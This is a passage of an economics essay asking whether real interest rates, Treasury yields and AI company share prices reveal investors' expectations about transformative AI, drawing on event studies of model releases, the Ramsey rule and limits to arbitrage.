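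*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* also includes a later concession that many investors with short timelines expect savings to remain useful in some outcomes. Jakob sees this as another reason to distrust the interest-rate argument. It does weaken premise 1, because people who expect to need their savings will keep saving, but it strengthens premise 3, because it gives believers in short timelines more reason to bet.

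### Too few believers with too little money

A bet can be worth making and still not move the price if the people making it have too little money. One commenter on the post by Chow and colleagues argued that a price can reflect only what traders have thought about, and that a search of trading firms' internal messages would turn up nothing on AI timelines and interest rates. Another discussed Jane Street, a trading firm where many people apparently know the arguments about AI, and wrote that nobody there bets the firm's money on where interest rates will be in several years. An employee who wanted to make that bet would have to leave and find someone willing to put up hundreds of millions of dollars.

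Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who believes in short timelines, has since raised more than that. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that a debate with Aschenbrenner had inspired the original post, and that Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise once bond traders recognize the prospect of transformative AI. He also said that Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reportedly had $1.5 billion, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of the $17 trillion of Treasuries in private hands.

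Halperin replies that a price depends on the marginal trader, who is undecided between buying and selling at the current price, rather than on the average opinion, and that people with unusually good information have the strongest reason to trade until the price reflects their view. Other commenters similarly argued that it would be surprising if traders had never considered AI timelines, since doing so could make them very rich.

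Investors who expect transformative AI would struggle to move Treasury yields by selling bonds, because many people want to buy them. As these investors sell, yields rise slightly, and pension funds that have never thought about AI buy at the better yield. To raise the rate by three percentage points, the sellers would have to offer more bonds than all these buyers wanted. They may also earn far more from progress in AI by investing in a chipmaker than by betting the same amount against bonds, so their opinions will probably affect share prices long before they affect the 30-year real rate.

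### Planning to survive

People who expected extinction might also save more than the theory predicts. A card player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be an ace, because otherwise nothing they do matters. By the same logic, someone who fears extinction should plan for survival and keep saving for retirement.

The analogy is flawed, because the card player cares only about winning, while a saver can enjoy spending money before the end. But the gain from spending early is small. Suppose someone has $4 million to last 40 years, earns no interest, and plans to spend $100,000 a year. They learn that there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years. With σ = 1, the best response is to spend about $178,000 a year for the first five years and, if they survive, $89,000 a year after that. This large change benefits them only as much as spending 4% more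 each year under the old plan would. Many people would not bother to change their plans. If most didn't, interest rates would rise much less than the Ramsey rule predicts, even if everyone believed the warning.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the risk of their own death. In November 2023 Chow and colleagues added an American survey in which people who were pessimistic about their lifespan saved less, even after the researchers allowed for income, attitudes to risk and cognitive ability. They also cite an experiment in Malawi, where people who learned they would probably live longer than they had thought invested more in crops and livestock.

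Nuclear war is closer to a shared risk of extinction, but the evidence about it conflicts. The blog post linked fear of nuclear war to lower saving. In the later paper, Chow and colleagues report that greater fear went with more saving in the United States, but that a comparison of 19 countries suggested the opposite. Until someone resolves this contradiction, these studies cannot support either side.

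### How well markets have foreseen surprises

Chow and colleagues give two examples of how perceptive markets can be. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, investors seem to have worked out, before any definitive information was public, that the company responsible was Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian, who was working at the American defence think tank RAND, used the share prices of metal producers to investigate what secret material the new hydrogen bombs contained. Lithium shares had soared while the others were flat, so he correctly concluded that it was lithium. RAND's leaders suppressed his paper.

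Chow and colleagues say lithium shares rose 461%, but not over what period. Halperin himself warned the Future of Life Institute against reading too much into "cutesy anecdotes". People retell the story of lithium because its rise revealed a secret, and forget the other metals that rose for no reason. In both cases, moreover, there was a fact to discover, which some people already knew or had good reason to suspect, whereas nobody in 2023 knew when transformative AI would arrive.

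The stock market showed less foresight in early 2020. American shares began to crash on about 20 February, although a post on the EA Forum had warned about the new coronavirus on 26 January, and some commenters under the post by Chow and colleagues remembered preparing for a pandemic by early February. Others defended the market. In one forecasting tournament in mid-January, only one participant thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people, and 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. This defence explains why the market fell when it did, but it doesn't fully excuse the delay, because if the chance of a disaster rose gradually through early February, share prices should have fallen gradually too.

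Foreseeing the pandemic was also much easier than foreseeing how markets would react. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, bought put options, which pay out when shares fall. At one point they were worth 50 times what he had paid, but the market recovered so quickly that he ended up with ten times his stake. Yudkowsky accepts that people could predict greater volatility in share prices, but knows of nobody who predicted the whole sequence of a crash, an even steeper recovery and then high inflation. He thinks predicting how real interest rates will respond to AI is more like predicting that sequence. A bet like Christiano's could fail even if AI arrived on schedule, for instance because a central bank reacted unexpectedly.

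As people began working from home during the pandemic, some who wanted shares in the video-call company Zoom (ticker ZM) mistakenly bought Zoom Technologies (ticker ZOOM), an unrelated and apparently dormant company. Its share price soared in March 2020, then plunged, and fell further after trading was suspended. This is weak evidence about interest rates, because pricing errors in a tiny company's shares are hard to correct, while Treasuries are among the easiest assets to buy and sell in large amounts.

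All these episodes lasted for days, weeks or months. A trader who makes three-month forecasts can learn from 120 results in 30 years, and an employer can dismiss those who are usually wrong, but a trader who makes a 30-year forecast gets one result, probably after retiring. Waiting is also expensive. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that four years before an American presidential election, betting markets give absurdly high chances to people who will never win. Betting against them would tie up a trader's money, as on Manifold, and the trader might run out of money before the election. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage.

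Halperin points out that a large part of a share's value comes from profits more than ten years away, so investors constantly have to think about the distant future. That shows they make long-range forecasts, but not that the forecasts are accurate. The research Chow and colleagues would like to see includes tests of how well markets predict over long periods.

For this reason Halperin finds market prices most useful as evidence against very short timelines, such as AI that transforms the world by 2027. But a bet on extinction may be least worth making over such short periods, because there is the least time for other investors to come to agree and for the winners to spend their money.

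### Why growth and extinction need separate answers

Believers in transformative AI have limited capital, and long-range forecasting is difficult, whether they expect extinction or rapid growth. Those who bet on extinction have the further problem that they would not live to collect. If AI brought rapid growth instead, everyone would see it in the economic statistics, and people who had shorted bonds could collect their profits.

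Investors therefore have a much better reason to bet on growth than on extinction. Premise 1, however, is stronger for extinction, because new goods and unequal gains could break the link between growth and interest rates, but neither matters to people who expect to die. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone without warning can learn almost nothing from bond prices. But anyone who predicts years of widely shared 30% growth has to explain why investors would overlook a bet that could make them rich while money still mattered.

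## What bond and share prices show as AI has advanced

Anyone who bet in January 2023 that long-term real interest rates would rise has made money so far. The yields on US inflation-linked Treasuries have changed as follows:

| | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1.36% | 1.40% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 2.31% |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.40% | 2.96% |

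The first three rows are monthly averages from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. The last row is a single day's reading from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The 10-year yield then rose to an average of 2.78% in October 2026, according to FRED. From 2003 to 2024, only November 2008, during the financial crisis, had a higher monthly average. If the 30-year yield rose as much as the 10-year yield after early August, it reached about 3.3%.

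Suppose someone shorted a fund of inflation-linked Treasuries with a 20-year duration in January 2023, and the fund's yield moved with the 30-year yield. By August 2026, the rise in yield would have cut the fund's price by about 26%. A short seller must also pay the fund's interest, about 8% after inflation, so the gain would have been closer to 20%, before fees and any real return on the sale proceeds. A three-percentage-point jump in rates would have earned more than twice as much.

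If only AI had changed, a rise of 1.5 points would mean, in the 2023 model, that investors had gone from expecting no transformative AI to seeing about a one-in-four chance of it by 2043. But the timing of the rise fits AI's progress poorly. Between October 2023 and October 2025, while OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the 30-year yield fell slightly, from 2.48% to 2.41%.

### Oil, deficits and data centres

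Factors other than AI pushed up bond yields in 2026. In mid-September the ordinary 10-year yield, which includes expected inflation, touched 5.04%, its highest since July 2007. Xinhua's *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) attributes the rise to oil prices, the war against Iran, government spending and expected tighter monetary policy. Traders had priced in a 92% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Inflation-linked yields exclude expected inflation, but they still rise when investors expect the Fed to fight inflation with higher rates.

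Companies building data centres also need to borrow. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that real borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy* also attributes higher rates to technology companies' debt. If that is right, AI has raised interest rates through the competition for savings that Halperin described. This would show that companies expect AI to be profitable, which is a much weaker belief than expecting it to make the economy grow by 30% a year.

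The economist Robin Brooks thinks the main cause of higher bond yields is the American budget deficit. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), he looked at national saving and investment and found that the government's borrowing was large by historical standards, while companies' borrowing was nowhere near its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s. In the first week of November 2026, AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks argues that yields should have fallen too if AI borrowing had been holding them up, but they hardly moved.

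One week is a small sample, and other news could have hidden a fall in yields. Still, it is striking that yields stayed where they were, because investors who sell shares in a panic often buy Treasuries, which would also have lowered yields. If Brooks is right that investors demand extra interest because they worry about the government's debts, yields reflect that worry as well as investors' wish to save. Since the two can't be separated using the price alone, it is harder to infer AI forecasts from Treasuries.

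### What yields do when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by studying 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Investors learn something from each release about how fast AI is improving. Other news arrives at the same time, but its effects should roughly cancel out over many releases, unless a particular kind of news tends to coincide with them.

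Long-term yields fell around these dates. At some maturities the average fall was more than 10 basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point, and it lasted for about six weeks after the release. Much of it came before the release, possibly because some outsiders had already tried the models. Lower yields mean higher Treasury prices, but MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, a summary of an earlier version, wrongly reports that bond prices fell.

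Andrews and Farboodi tested whether luck could explain the result by replacing the real release dates with random trading days 5,000 times, keeping the same number in each year. They also corrected for having tested many bonds, since one of them might show a large change by chance. For the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the corrected p-value is 0.039, so random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. For 30 days on either side, it is 0.132, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. A second test, which keeps the release dates but shifts the record of yields forwards or backwards in time, gives p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the two periods.

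The pattern is clearer after accounting for what each release revealed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people predict when someone will announce the first general AI system. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around 17 of the releases and to a later date around the other 13. The falls in yields cluster around the 17, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the shorter and longer periods. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

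Yields fell on good news about AI progress but did not rise on bad news, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. Another Metaculus forecast, of the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. However, that forecast was already above 95% by late 2023 and had little room to rise, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the earliest releases.

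There are other reasons for caution. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so nearly every trading day that year was within 30 days of a release. Separating the overlapping effects requires assuming that every release affects yields in the same way and that the effects add up. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use, showed a clear reaction. News that changed investors' view of the whole economy would probably move Nvidia's shares, unless other effects happened to offset higher expected profits.

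The bond manager PIMCO tracked the real interest rate that investors expect for the five-year period starting five years later. This rate rose by about one percentage point between January 2023 and mid-2026. It had a net fall of about one point across the 43 days when a leading lab released a significant model, so it rose by about two points across all other days. PIMCO reports no test of whether this pattern could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the overall rise in yields since 2022 is even weaker evidence that investors have come to expect transformative AI, because yields fell when the most direct news about AI arrived.

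### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The 2023 argument predicts that yields will rise when investors come to expect rapid growth or extinction sooner. In September 2025 Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model of that kind to interpret the falls in yields. On their interpretation, the releases had made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or had made extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs to save seem less likely. By July 2026 they were more cautious. They now say that the model requires surprisingly large changes in belief, discuss several other explanations, and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. They still conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with it.

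The size of the implied changes explains why they became cautious. If σ, the strength of people's wish to smooth their consumption, is 2, the average release must have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, and all 30 together by 1.47 points. If the releases changed only the annual chance of an extreme outcome, that chance must have fallen by 2.93 percentage points in total. Because a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to put the annual chance of extinction or abundance at 2.93% or more in November 2022. That is close to Cotra's timelines, which Chow and colleagues said the bond market did not reflect. Someone who explains the falls this way cannot also use the low yields of 2022 as evidence that investors dismissed transformative AI.

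A comparison of two kinds of bond also suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. An ordinary Treasury and an inflation-linked one due on the same day would be equally worthless after extinction. A change in the chance of extinction should therefore not affect the ratio of their prices, and neither should a change in the chance of a world so rich that money no longer matters. The ratio did change for long-term bonds, although the evidence is only marginally significant.

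Lower expected growth would be consistent with investors doubting AI's benefits. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that investors may expect AI to displace workers, or to enrich entrepreneurs at most people's expense, but added that the study had no specific evidence for either explanation.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, shows that unequal gains could lower interest rates even if investors expect very fast growth. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth in Maresca's 2026 model rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who mainly hold safe bonds miss those gains and may lose wages, so they want to save more. Safe rates could then be low even if investors firmly believed in transformative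 AI. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares, which rises in the model from 6% to more than 20%, would be the better sign of that belief.

An earlier model of Maresca's also has AI replacing workers on a huge scale, but interest rates rise instead of falling. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI takes over all human work, and the income from that work goes to households in proportion to the capital they own when AI arrives. Households therefore compete to own capital beforehand. Lending money earns no share of that income, so nobody will lend without a much higher interest rate to make up for it. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The households in this model are identical, so nobody is left behind when AI arrives, whereas the result of the 2026 model depends on some people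 being left behind. Low rates are therefore evidence against the 2025 scenario, but little evidence for or against the 2026 one.

Another explanation is that faster growth would make American government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth brings in far more tax but adds little to government spending. Using official budget estimates, they calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the existing debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 70 basis points. An earlier set of 17 releases lowered the 10-year yield by 9 basis points over 15 days. By the same arithmetic, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 percentage points per release to cause that fall, which is much more plausible than the large changes in the simple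 model.

If so, falling yields would be a sign of mild optimism. But if releases made the debt safer, insurance against an American default over the next five years should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. The effect is also limited. Once investors consider the debt perfectly safe, yields can't fall any further on that account, while the rate needed to make people save keeps rising with expected growth. Safer debt could therefore offset the rise in yields from a modest belief in AI, but hardly the rise from a widespread expectation of 30% growth.

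All these explanations assume that AI releases lower yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) finds that the effect depends on the kind of release. The earlier research covered mostly closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. Björkegren added many open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open ones. Taken together, the releases had almost no effect on yields.

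The rise around open releases is the less certain of the two, since in some tests it is hard to tell from the general trend. If both results hold up, the technology alone cannot explain them, because open and closed models work similarly. Open models tend to be less capable, but Björkegren found that neither their capability nor their distance from the best models explained the difference. Investors may expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open ones to spread the gains more widely. Consumption smoothing would then raise interest rates after open releases, while something like Maresca's 2026 model would lower them after closed ones. Alternatively, open models may encourage more companies to borrow and invest. Under either explanation, the enormous cumulative changes in belief that the simple model implied for 30 releases mostly disappear.

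### What AI companies' shares can reveal

In an appendix to their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues call the attempt to extract AI timelines from share prices "simply futile". One reader added that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth if investors expected no AI boom, so there is nothing to compare its price with. Many people nonetheless look to the stock market to judge AI, because AI companies' shares are highly valued and respond to news about the industry.

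A high share price cannot show that investors think extinction is unlikely. Suppose an AI company's share costs $210. Leaving aside interest, an investor who is sure that humanity will survive and expects the share to be worth $210 next year would find this price fair. An investor who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will die, but expects the share to be worth $300 if humanity survives, would also find it fair. Comparing the share with a bond does not reveal which view investors hold, because extinction would make the bond worthless too.

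Rapid growth is no easier to detect. If companies' payments to shareholders grow at the same rate as the economy, g, the total value of shares is about 1/(r − g) times the current yearly payment, where r is the rate at which investors discount future payments. If we ignore risk, the Ramsey rule implies that r − g equals ρ + (σ − 1)g. With ρ at 1% and σ at 2, shares are worth 33 times the current payment when the economy grows by 2% a year, but only about 3 times when it grows by 30%. With σ at 1, the growth rate doesn't affect this multiple. A company whose profits outpaced the economy could still become more valuable, so a rise in AI shares might mean that investors expect these companies to win a larger part of an economy growing at an ordinary rate.

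High prices for AI shares could be a sign that people fear losing income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers a household that might suddenly lose much of its income this way. The typical household can't invest in private AI companies, so it buys shares in public ones as partial insurance. In the main example, total consumption jumps by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, leaving it with 25% less to spend. AI companies pay their shareholders much more just when the household most needs the money, so it will pay a high price for their shares.

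With no chance of such an event, AI shares and other shares would cost the same relative to their dividends. If the chance is 1% a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If one in five of these events also causes extinction, the figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because insurance has no value if everyone dies. I calculate from the same assumptions that a 1% chance of displacement without extinction lowers the interest rate on a safe one-year loan by about 2.4 percentage points. Expensive AI shares and low interest rates could therefore both come from people preparing for AI to take their jobs.

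Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper. He admits in a preface that one of its results, about when households would try to block AI, is wrong as stated. The share valuations do not depend on that result, but they do depend on the assumed size of the loss and on a strong dislike of risk. The example therefore shows that fear could double the price of AI shares, but it is not evidence that fear has done so.

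Companies' spending gives a more optimistic picture than bond yields do. Andrews and Farboodi report that Wachter and Wachter (2026) combine American technology companies' large investments in AI with the industry's own forecasts, and infer that expected economic growth is high, though very uncertain. The investments and forecasts reflect the views of people in the industry, who may be more confident than investors who hold Treasuries. Executives may also spend heavily because they fear losing customers to rivals, even if the industry as a whole will earn little from the investment.

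The Bank of England has warned that share valuations are high. Shareholders could lose money if AI disappoints, or if it succeeds but competition passes most of the benefit to customers. A crash in AI shares would therefore not by itself show that investors had given up on transformative AI.
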